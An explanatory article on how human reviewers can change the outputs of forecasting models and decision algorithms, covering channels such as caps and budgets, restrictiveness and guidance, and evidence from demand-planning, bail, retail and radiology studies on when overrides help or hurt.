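# Restricting how human overseers can change AI outputs

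## Ways a person can change a model's output

In many organisations, a statistical model or an AI system produces a first answer and a person reviews it before anyone acts on it. The answer may be a sales forecast, a diagnosis or a verdict on whether a news claim is true. Usually the person can also change the answer, and the system's designer has to decide how. The designer might provide an empty box and accept whatever the person types, or accept only corrections of a certain kind or size. A channel is any route by which a person's input can change an AI system's output.

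For decades, product demand planners have used software to extrapolate past sales and then adjusted the resulting forecasts themselves. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) cites a large food company whose staff changed 91% of its statistical forecasts.

Suppose a model forecasts that a product will sell 100 units next week. The model works from past sales, and its data don't show that a supermarket will run a promotion on the product that week. The planner who receives the forecast knows about the promotion and expects it to add 40 units. How much the final forecast reflects this depends on how the planner is allowed to change the model's output.

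### Nine channels

- The planner deletes the 100 and types 140. Nothing prevents them from typing 400, or 90. This is free-form editing, which lets the person change any part of the output to anything.
- The planner tells the model in words about the promotion, and the model produces a new forecast. That takes a model that can act on text. In an inventory game that Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, ran with 69 participants, one version had a language model place the orders while the player could offer it strategic advice every four periods.
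- The software asks only how far the forecast should move because of things the model does not use. The planner enters +40 and the software does the addition. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call this the private information adjustment and contrast it with the direct forecast, the person's own estimate of the whole answer.
- A form asks about single factors: how deep the discount is, how many shops take part, what the last such promotion sold. The software works out the total.
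- The software accepts changes of up to 10 units, so the planner can get to 110 and no further. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, put a cap like this on one group in an experiment on forecasting students' test results. Members of that group who used the model could move each of its forecasts by at most 10 percentiles.
- The planner may change a few forecasts by any amount and must leave the others alone. Another of Dietvorst and colleagues' groups could overrule the model on 10 forecasts out of 20. A planner with such a budget has to decide whether this promotion deserves one of the changes.
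- The software offers a shortlist, say 100, 120 and 140, and the planner picks 140. If the list stops at 120, the planner is stuck with 120. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, call a model's shortlist an action set. In their wildfire game a single setting controls its length, from the model's top choice alone up to every possible action.
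- The model's confident forecasts go straight to the warehouse, and the planner decides only the uncertain ones. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied this kind of confidence-based routing in fact-checking. It has an awkward side in the running example: a model with no data on the promotion may be quite confident in its 100, and then the planner never sees the case.
- The planner rejects the 100 and supplies nothing in its place. Someone must have settled beforehand what happens next, for instance that last week's order stands or that a manager decides.

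A designer can combine these. A form that asks for the promotion's effect can also refuse any answer above 60.

The designer also chooses where in the process people can intervene. A forecast of 100 usually feeds a second program that works out how much to order, and the planner could change either the forecast or the order. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues that tested the first option at a US car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecast inputs, while the algorithm still computed the orders, raised profit by 4.92% on average.

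### Support systems and private information

Software that gives a planner a forecast and a way to change it is a decision support system. *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) requires only that such a system support decision makers rather than replace them, and that people use it where no fixed procedure yields the whole decision. It traces the term to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton, who wanted companies to spend more of their computing effort on managers' decisions and less on routine processing. In 1970, Little opened a paper by complaining that managers practically never used the models that management scientists built for them.

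Gorry and Scott Morton sorted decisions by how much of the work a person could write down as a rule. Problems at one end, such as computing an economic order quantity, can be solved with a formula. For problems at the other end, people could not write a rule for finding the problem, devising solutions, or choosing among them. The promotion forecast lies in between. An algorithm can extrapolate ordinary weeks, but it may not be able to predict the effect of a particular promotion in particular shops, at least until someone collects the data.

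In an override, a person replaces a model's output or recommendation with a different one, as when a planner types 140 over the software's 100. Reporting +40 is not quite an override, because the software still produces the answer, using the planner's figure as an input.

Private information is anything a person knows that helps predict the right answer but that the model does not use. It need not be secret. A promotion that the whole sales department knows about still counts if the model does not use it. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of what a doctor learns by talking with a patient. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, treat such knowledge as the reason to let people adjust an algorithm's predictions even when the algorithm is more accurate on average than they are.

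Information is private only if it helps predict the outcome and the model doesn't already use it. A rumour that predicts nothing doesn't qualify, however exclusive it is. If the model already takes the promotion calendar into account, the planner who adds 40 counts the promotion twice. The review *Forecasting* (2020) lists this error among the common ways adjustments do damage. What counts as private therefore changes when the model changes. The language models in Baek and colleagues' study used general knowledge that the classical ordering algorithm lacked, for example that swimwear sells by season. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revises the forecast in place of the planner. The agent's designers restricted it too, allowing only certain kinds of revision and requiring evidence for them.

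### Doing better together, and how to measure it

Designers mostly hope for complementarity, a result in which person and model together do better than either alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal version. Write L_H for the person's average error when working alone, L_AI for the model's, and L_HAI for the error of the two together. Complementarity holds when

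L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

Suppose the planner alone misses by 25 units on average and the model alone by 20. If the two together miss by 22, the model has helped the planner, but the company would get better forecasts from the model alone. Involving the planner improves the forecasts only if the joint error is below 20. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the joint answer can differ from both starting answers. For example, a planner who would have guessed 170 unaided may settle on 140 after seeing the model's forecast of 100.

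The condition is a yes-or-no test on an average, so it doesn't show how large the gain is or who gets it. Baek and colleagues looked at who gets it. Players who saw the combined recommendation of a classical ordering algorithm and a language model, then placed the order themselves, scored 0.534 on a normalised profit scale. The same combination scored 0.482 with no person involved. Players who saw only the classical algorithm's recommendation scored 0.466. The test is a little unusual because that group is the nearest thing in the experiment to people working alone. Nobody can observe the same person playing the same game both with and without help, so the researchers compared the spread of scores across groups to calculate a lower bound on the share of players who beat both their own solo result and the AI's. That lower bound was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

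For forecasts, a simple yardstick is the mean absolute error: take the gap between each forecast and what happened, ignore its sign, and average the gaps. In symbols,

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |actual − forecast|.

If the product sells 140 units, the model's 100 has an absolute error of 40. The mean absolute percentage error divides each gap by the actual figure before averaging:

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual.

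The same miss of 40 now counts as 28.6%. Researchers like percentages because they put large and small products on one scale, but the two measures can give opposite results on whether a person helped. Suppose one product sells 1,000 units and another sells 20, and the model misses the first by 100 and the second by 2. A planner's changes cut the first miss to 60 but raise the second to 8. The mean absolute error falls from 51 to 34, but the average percentage error rises from 10% to 23% because the small product's miss has grown from 10% of sales to 40%. Readers of a claim that overrides help or hurt should check which measure it uses.

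### Restrictiveness and guidance

The vocabulary for comparing channels comes largely from Mark Silver, an information systems researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. By his account, researchers on decision support in the late 1980s wrote much more about how to build the systems than about what they contained. In *Descriptive Analysis for Computer-Based Decision Support*, Silver (1988) proposed describing a system at three levels: what it can do, how its parts look to the user, and how the whole system affects the way people decide. Restrictiveness and guidance belong to the third level.

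Restrictiveness is the degree to which a decision support system limits what its users can do, for example by rejecting any number above 110. Guidance is advice from the system on when or how to intervene, which the user may ignore. For example, the system might accept 140 but first show a message that changes of this size have usually made forecasts worse. Restrictions can also apply to the steps a person takes to reach an answer. Goodwin and colleagues mention a system that leaves out complicated forecasting methods where they might do harm, and one that makes planners record a reason for an adjustment before moving on to the next product.

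Silver started from the premise that every decision support system restricts its users, since no program offers every possible way of reaching a decision. A builder could therefore deliberately choose how restrictive to make a system. In *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness* (Silver, 1988), people used three systems and ranked them from most to least restrictive. The rankings broadly agreed, with substantial differences between users. For example, a 10-unit cap on adjustments will hardly bother a planner who only makes small corrections, but it will frustrate one who has just heard about a sales promotion and wants to make a larger change.

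Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems*, tied both attributes to a disagreement about what designers should do. Some researchers thought a support system should move its users towards a way of deciding that the designer has chosen, which Silver called directed change. Others thought it should help people change in whatever direction they found useful. Most of the restrictions on overrides in later experiments are directed, because the designer judges which overrides are mistakes and builds the system to prevent them.

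A system can also steer its users' judgments by accident, as Silver (1991) observed in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*. A box that already contains the number 100 plausibly pulls the planner towards 100, even if the programmer put it there only to save typing. Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, takes two kinds of deliberate guidance from Silver. Informative guidance gives users relevant material, such as what earlier promotions sold, and leaves the conclusion to them. Suggestive guidance recommends a step, such as "consider raising this forecast".

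### How wide to make the channel

Restricting how a person can change a model's output can keep out their mistakes, but it can also keep out their knowledge. The mistakes are common enough to matter. Goodwin and colleagues report that forecasters see patterns in random ups and downs, and that some adjust numbers merely to justify their role. The *Forecasting* review also lists optimism and office politics as sources of mistakes.

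A cap of middling width can be worse than no cap. Suppose the promotion falls in one week out of ten. In that week the planner's change removes 35 units of error. In each of the other nine weeks the planner makes a needless change that adds 5 units. Without a cap, the planner adds 45 units of error and removes only 35. A cap of 10 units makes the result worse because it allows all the needless changes but limits the useful correction to 10 units. Allowing only one change in the ten weeks works well if the planner saves it for the promotion.

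Another planner might leave ordinary weeks alone but, once in the ten weeks, believe a baseless rumour and add 60 units. With free editing, this planner also does net harm, adding 60 units of error and removing 35. The cap helps here because it cuts the damage from 60 units to 10, so the harmful and helpful changes cancel out. The right restriction therefore depends on which mistakes people make, and a designer can't choose it reliably without examining those mistakes.

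These calculations also assume that the restriction won't change how people behave, but it might. In an experiment comparing restrictiveness with guidance, Goodwin and colleagues found that many people who were blocked from making small changes made larger ones instead.

A narrower channel is not always safer. In Baek and colleagues' game, the average score was 0.464 when players could only advise the language model, slightly below the 0.482 the system reached alone and well below the 0.534 of players who placed the final order. The advisers, unlike those players, could intervene only every fourth period, so the result does not show that giving advice in words is itself a worse channel.

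### What the experiments count as success

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where the right answer eventually becomes known, so a researcher can score every change a person makes. A forecast of next week's sales, for example, can be checked against the actual sales. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, the students had real test results, and participants earned a smaller bonus as their average error grew.

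Some studies score profit instead of accuracy, and the most accurate order is not always the most profitable. In Baek and colleagues' game, profit was the margin on each unit sold minus a holding cost on each unit left over. If the margin is 9 and the holding cost is 1, running out is far more expensive than overstocking. In the simplest one-period version of the problem, the best order is then the quantity that covers demand with probability 9/(9+1), or 90%. A planner who orders 160 when the best forecast is 140 may well be right, even though the order looks inaccurate.

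When there is no outcome to check a decision against, researchers need another standard. Parkes asked 122 novices whether to liquidate a failing company or keep it trading, and counted "liquidate" as correct because three insolvency practitioners had all chosen it. This measures agreement with experts, which is a weaker standard than being right. Neither expert agreement nor accuracy against outcomes covers other reasons for having a person involved, such as being able to stop a harmful action.

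## Checking whether people's changes improve the output

Before restricting people's changes, a designer should check whether the current changes improve the output. This requires records that many systems don't keep. If the software overwrites the model's forecast of 100 with the planner's 140, nobody can later work out which number was closer to the actual result.

### What to record and how to score it

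For each case, the designer needs a record of the model's original output, the person's change, the reason for it and what eventually happened. The record should include cases that the person reviewed and left alone, because missing a bad output is also a mistake. It also helps to record the model's version, since what counts as private information changes with the model.

The designer then scores the original and the changed version against the outcome, using the same measure for both. Demand planners call the difference between the scores "forecast value added". Finally, the designer splits the results by person, reason and type of case, since an average can hide differences between these groups.

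Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and reviewers change 200 of them. Eighty changes fix an error, 100 introduce one, and 20 replace one wrong answer with another, so the reviewers add 20 errors overall. Taking away their editing rights would reduce errors overall, but it would also block the 60 changes that cite a fact missing from the model's input, a large majority of which fix an error.

| Reason given | Changes | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | No effect | Net gain |
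|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a fact missing from the input | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 | +40 |
| Anything else | 140 | 30 | 90 | 20 | −60 |
| All changes | 200 | 80 | 100 | 20 | −20 |

If the designer had accepted only the 60 changes that cited a missing fact, the final outputs would have contained 40 fewer errors than the model's own outputs.

The overall loss in this example could be due to chance. If each change that mattered were equally likely to fix an error or introduce one, a gap of 20 or more would occur about one time in six. A split of 50 to 10 would almost never happen by chance. But someone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find one that makes the changes look helpful by chance, so it makes sense to check the pattern on later cases before building a rule on it. The table also treats all errors as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the designer should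 weight them by how much harm they do.

People need to write down their reasons when they make a change, before anyone knows the outcome. *Against your better judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends that companies make managers justify adjustments in writing and then assess the results. Companies seem to find this hard. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record reasons, but none of the four they observed directly did it effectively.

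A rule based on reasons may also change the reasons people give. Once reviewers learn that "the model didn't have this fact" gets a change accepted, some will write it every time. The gain of 40 is therefore an estimate of what the rule would achieve if people kept behaving as they did before it.

### Sixty thousand sales forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, scored more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a food company, a pharmaceutical firm, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At every company except the retailer, planners' changes lowered the average percentage error, by 3.6 percentage points across the three. This gain was modest for the work involved, since the pharmaceutical firm alone spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on 17 forecast review meetings.

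The effect of a change depended on its size and direction. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and often did damage. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes some nerve, so planners make one only when they have good information. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones. At the three companies outside retail, more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, probably out of optimism. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if those companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. They don't recommend the ban, because most companies couldn't realistically work that way. The calculation also holds only if planners would have made the same downward changes under the ban.

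Before scoring anyone's changes, a designer has to ask what the person was trying to estimate. At the retailer, upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65% when scored against actual sales. That comparison was unfair, because the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not likely sales. We still don't know whether their numbers were good, since the retailer had never checked whether the adjustments led to too much stock or too little.

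Later evidence is not much more favorable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

### When some outcomes never appear

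Sales forecasts are fairly easy to score because the company sees its actual sales whichever forecast it used. Bail decisions are harder to score because the court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them. The missing outcomes aren't random, because the judge chose whom to detain. Lenders have the same problem with the loans they refuse.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to evaluate judges' overrides of an algorithm. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, the algorithm scores each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. Judges may override it for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The study measured misconduct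 before trial, meaning that the defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime.

A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one without being any better at predicting it, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they are compared with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. If 14 of the judge's 80 commit misconduct and only 11 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge's overrides made the selection worse.

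Some of the algorithm's 80 were in jail, however, so their outcomes are missing. To fill the gap, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a given shift. On average, then, different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The calculation went as follows:

1. Take all defendants at or below some risk score.
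2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants whom the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how much misconduct would have occurred if judges had released everyone in the group.
4. Repeat for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

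The random assignment matters because without it, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

With it, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that figure is less certain (its standard error is 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, but would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. The judges were apparently detaining people who posed slightly less risk than those they released.

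Local law requires judges to consider only this definition of misconduct, though they may care about other things. The results held up when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. In a setting where people have several legitimate goals, such as sentencing, the same method would count some reasonable disagreements as mistakes.

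The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't predict who would be in this group. The only background trait that did was having worked in law enforcement, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who didn't used the information available to it in much the same way.

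The groups differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They also overreacted after a hearing involving an unrelated defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

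These comparisons counted a judge as better than the algorithm unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse, so some of the "better" judges probably did do worse. As a group, they still cut misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5. Angelova and colleagues warn that the estimates for individual judges are generally too noisy to show how well a particular judge performs. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore struggle to identify them.

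Improving the algorithm might work better. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, so much of the information they had and the algorithm lacked was already on paper. The researchers suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges rely on. It is unclear how typical the city is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI and judicial decisions and found limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

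### Following overrides in some shops and ignoring them in others

A company that controls its own decisions can get the missing outcomes by running an experiment. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran one with an American car-parts retailer, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. The retailer had a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores, and its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices. Once a store drops a part, nobody can see how well it would have sold there, so the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

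Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%, because most of the range consisted of mature or declining products, where overrides lost money. But for parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for the algorithm to learn from, but the retailer's buyers talk to the original manufacturers, who know early on which parts are selling because dealerships buy from them to repair cars under warranty.

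The pattern is the same as in the invented table, but here a designer could act on it without asking anyone for their reasons. The company could accept overrides on new parts and refuse them on old ones, since a buyer can't easily disguise a ten-year-old part as a new one.

A later field experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that letting merchants adjust forecast inputs raised profit by 4.92%, as mentioned earlier. The two experiments differ in more than the stage at which people intervened, so they don't prove that changing inputs is better than changing decisions.

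In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues work out when a person's changes reduce error. Write ε for the model's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and η for the person's change. The variance of the final error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Any changes that vary from case to case add var(η). They make up for it only if they tend to run against the model's errors, so that the person raises forecasts that are too low and lowers ones that are too high. The final error varies less than the model's only when

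cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

Changes improve the forecasts only if their correlation with the model's errors is below −½ times the changes' standard deviation divided by the errors' standard deviation. If the errors have a standard deviation of 50 units, changes with a standard deviation of 20 need a correlation below −0.2, while changes with a standard deviation of 60 need one below −0.6. A planner with real information can therefore still make the forecasts worse by making changes that are too large.

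The merchants' changes in the experiment improved the output overall. They added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. Nearly all of the profit gain came from the 20% of products with the highest gross margins, and overrides on some low-margin products lost money.

People can improve a model's accuracy without knowing anything special about the case in front of them. If the model's forecasts are always about 10 units too low, a planner who adds 10 to each one will improve accuracy, but a line of code would do the same.

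### Looking for knowledge behind a bad change

Scoring shows whether people's changes, as made, improve the output. A designer choosing a restriction also needs to know whether the changes that make it worse reflect useful knowledge, because limiting people to a narrower set of changes might capture that knowledge.

Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 for each of 40 weeks. A planner leaves 20 of the forecasts alone and raises the other 20 to 200. Sales turn out to be 100 in each week the planner left alone and 130 in each week the planner raised. The raised forecasts missed by 70, while the model's would have missed by only 30. But the planner correctly identified every week in which sales would exceed the model's forecast. Banning the changes would have discarded that knowledge, whereas software that converted each raise into an increase of 30 would have made every forecast exactly right.

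*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a statistical test and applied it to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals have a standard risk score for these patients, calculated from nine inputs. The test pairs patients whose inputs are nearly identical. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two patients' admission decisions. The analyst then counts the wrong decisions in the shuffled data and repeats the process many times. If the doctors were using nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swaps should make little difference to the number of errors. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the doctors were using other information that improved their decisions.

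They were, even though the risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors overall. A comparison of accuracy alone would have favoured automating the decision.

Near-identical cases are rare when the input is something like an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace them with cases that look alike to the models. The analyst first chooses a class of models, which could be a handful of existing products or every possible model of some type. Write X for the input, Y for the outcome and f for a model. A group of cases S is indistinguishable to the class if, for every f in it,

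|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. In words, no model's predictions say much about which cases within the group will turn out one way or the other. The analyst then checks whether the person's predictions do. If their covariance with the outcome inside the group is clearly different from zero, the person is adding something that the models miss.

The size of the covariance, c, also sets a minimum gain. If outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, a line that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement within the group will have a mean squared error at least 4c² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. If c is 0.1 and α is negligible, the gain is at least 0.04. For comparison, always predicting 0.5 for a fair coin gives a mean squared error of 0.25.

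The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition to detect partly or fully collapsed lungs. They took the majority view of five radiologists as the right answer and tested three other radiologists. Overall, the three did about as well as the models. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, so they couldn't separate the sick from the healthy within that group. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in the group who didn't have the condition. They also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those who did, so whether a hospital should use their judgement depends on how it weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

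These radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the models did, so they were getting more out of the same image. A newer model might manage that too, so the test needs repeating whenever the model changes. The result is also a problem for designers who send people only the cases on which models disagree, because that rule would have sent the radiologists none of these 148 patients' X-rays.

Alur and colleagues note that the method needs a well-defined measure of error and conditions that stay the same over time, and that it doesn't cover situations in which the prediction changes the outcome.

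### When the person making the change has other interests

The bad overrides described so far were mostly honest mistakes, but some people change an output because someone else wants them to. Accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer and described the results in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, published in FM magazine. A model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. Some stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners.

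In one product category, managers overrode about 48% of the model's recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10%, they accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved. But they added value for new products and parts with volatile demand.

Managers overrode the model about equally often for company stores and independent stores, so a designer who tracked only the override rate would have missed the difference in what they changed. When managers overrode the model, they removed a recommended part 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores. Managers reported that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers tended to go along with the owners, and their stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

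Limiting the size or number of changes wouldn't deal with this very well, since the managers would still want to use their remaining changes to please the owners. The researchers suggest changing the incentives instead, for instance by selling on consignment, so that the store owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. To find the problem, the designer has to split the record by who gains from each change as well as by who made it.

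Incentives can also affect how often people agree with a model. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges may therefore accept recommendations they privately doubt, and those cases will appear in the record as agreement between person and model.

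## Letting people change a model's number freely

When planners can enter any number, they tend to choose one between the model's forecast and their own guess. If the model forecasts 100 and a planner guesses 140, the planner might enter 120. If planners do this every week, the forecasts lose part of what the planners know and take on part of what they get wrong, even though each compromise feels sensible.

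Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong modelled this problem in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A feature is any fact about the case that helps predict the outcome. The outcome depends on public features, which are available to both the algorithm and the person, and private features, which are available only to the person. The algorithm makes a prediction from the public features, and the person sees that prediction before making the final one. A company's confidential sales history counts as public if the algorithm has it.

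The algorithm is also assumed to make the best possible use of the public features, so private information is the only good reason to change its prediction. If A is the algorithm's prediction and v is the amount by which the private features should move it, the best final prediction is A + v. In a week with no private information, v is zero.

Balakrishnan and colleagues suspected that people do something else, which they call naive advice weighting. If H is the person's own prediction, the final one is

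final = w × H + (1 − w) × A,

where the weight w is the same in every case, whatever the person knows about the case. Someone with a w of 0.5 always splits the difference, and someone with a w of 0.2 always stays close to the algorithm. The constant weight is what makes this naive. A planner who used a w of 1 in promotion weeks and 0 in all others would be weighting advice too, but would be using what they know to set the weight.

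### Three guesses and one forecast

Take three weeks in which the model forecasts 100 and the planner gives both numbers equal weight.

In the first week, the planner knows about a promotion that will add 40 units and guesses 140. In the second, there is no promotion, but the planner sees that sales have climbed for three weeks and again guesses 140. The model has already used those three weeks of sales, and 100 is the best forecast.

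In the third week, the planner reads the sales history too pessimistically and would expect 70 units from it alone. The planner also knows that a competitor's shop is closed for repairs, which should add 20 sales, and so guesses 90. The best forecast is 120, which is the model's 100 plus the 20 from the closure.

| What lies behind the guess | Planner's guess | Best forecast | Average of guess and model | Error of the average | Error of the model alone |
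|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real promotion worth +40 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 20 too low | 40 too low |
| Misread sales history | 140 | 100 | 120 | 20 too high | None |
| Misread sales history and a real cue worth +20 | 90 | 120 | 95 | 25 too low | 20 too low |

The planner defers too much to the model in the first week and too little in the second. A different constant weight can't fix both, because raising w helps in the first week and hurts equally in the second. Software that averaged the two numbers more cleverly would have the same problem, because the weeks differ only in where the 140 came from, and the software would receive 100 and 140 both times.

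In the third week, no average works. Any average of 90 and 100 lies between them, so averaging lowers the forecast even though the planner has useful information that sales are rising. The formula would give 120 only if w were −2.

### What a constant weight costs

The planner's guess can be split into the model's prediction, the private information and a misreading of the public data, which we can call e. So H = A + v + e. Putting this into the formula and subtracting the best prediction, A + v, leaves

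error = w × e − (1 − w) × v.

The first term is the part of the planner's misreading that they keep, and the second is the part of their private information that they discard. In the third week, e is −30 and v is 20, which gives −15 − 10 = −25, as in the table.

If misreadings and private information are unrelated, the average squared error is w²E + (1 − w)²V, where E and V are the average squares of e and v. Suppose that private information worth 40 units turns up in one week out of four, so V is 400, and that misreadings are typically about 20 units in either direction, so E is also 400. The best constant weight is then V/(V + E), or 0.5, which leaves an average squared error of 200, or a typical miss of about 14 units.

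A planner does better if they can tell ordinary weeks from weeks when they have private information. If they ignore their own guess in ordinary weeks and give it a weight of 0.8 in the others, the average squared error falls to 80 and the typical miss to about 9 units. In the weeks when they step in, their forecast still includes most of their error in reading the sales history. They would have no avoidable error left if, in those weeks, they ignored their own reading of the history and added 40 to the model's number.

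### What the experiments found

In the first of three experiments, online participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. The results confirmed the bias towards naive advice weighting, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. At those rates, an average error of 10 units without the bias would become 12 to about 16 units with it.

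The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people which features the algorithm uses. For the planner, that could be a line under the forecast: "Uses two years of weekly sales, price and season. Does not use promotions." Although participants still couldn't see how the algorithm combined its inputs, feature transparency helped them judge when and how far to depart from it, and cut prediction error by 25%.

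This would help in the first two invented weeks. The planner learns that the model doesn't use promotions and can move the forecast by the full 40. They also learn that it does use recent sales, so their worry about the last three weeks is no reason to change anything. It helps less in the third week, because a planner can know that the model ignores competitors' closures, give their own guess of 90 more weight for that reason, and make the forecast worse.

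The third experiment tried to stop participants from averaging the two predictions. It taught them to use only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the model's prediction. In the third week, that means starting from 100 and estimating how much the closed shop should change it. Error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference isn't a clean measure of what the teaching would add to feature transparency.

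Participants could still enter any number throughout, so both remedies guided them without restricting them. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* goes further by having people supply only the adjustment and leaving the rest to the software.

### Why more trust doesn't solve it

Another way to improve how people use a model is to increase their trust in it. Researchers have documented algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they are accurate, and have tried many ways to reduce it. But for someone who uses a constant weight w, greater trust only lowers w in every case.

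In the numerical example, suppose a training course lowers the planner's weight from 0.5 to 0.3. In weeks without private information, a misreading of 20 units now adds 6 units of error instead of 10. In promotion weeks, however, the planner discards 28 of the 40 units instead of 20, and the average squared error rises from 200 to 232. The course would help a stubborn planner who started at 0.8, whose average squared error is 272. But no single weight could bring the average below 200, whereas knowing which weeks call for a change brought it down to 80.

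Getting people to accept a model's output can conflict with getting good decisions from the person and model together. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that people took up algorithmic recommendations more often when they could adjust them, but that their adjustments made the final decisions worse. A company that measured only uptake would have judged this a success despite the drop in decision quality.

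*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes two experiments with similar findings. In one, by Greiner and colleagues, participants estimated Airbnb prices and trusted the algorithm more when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise. That framing might well make someone less stubborn, but they still wouldn't know whether the algorithm had accounted for a detail such as a noisy bar under a particular flat.

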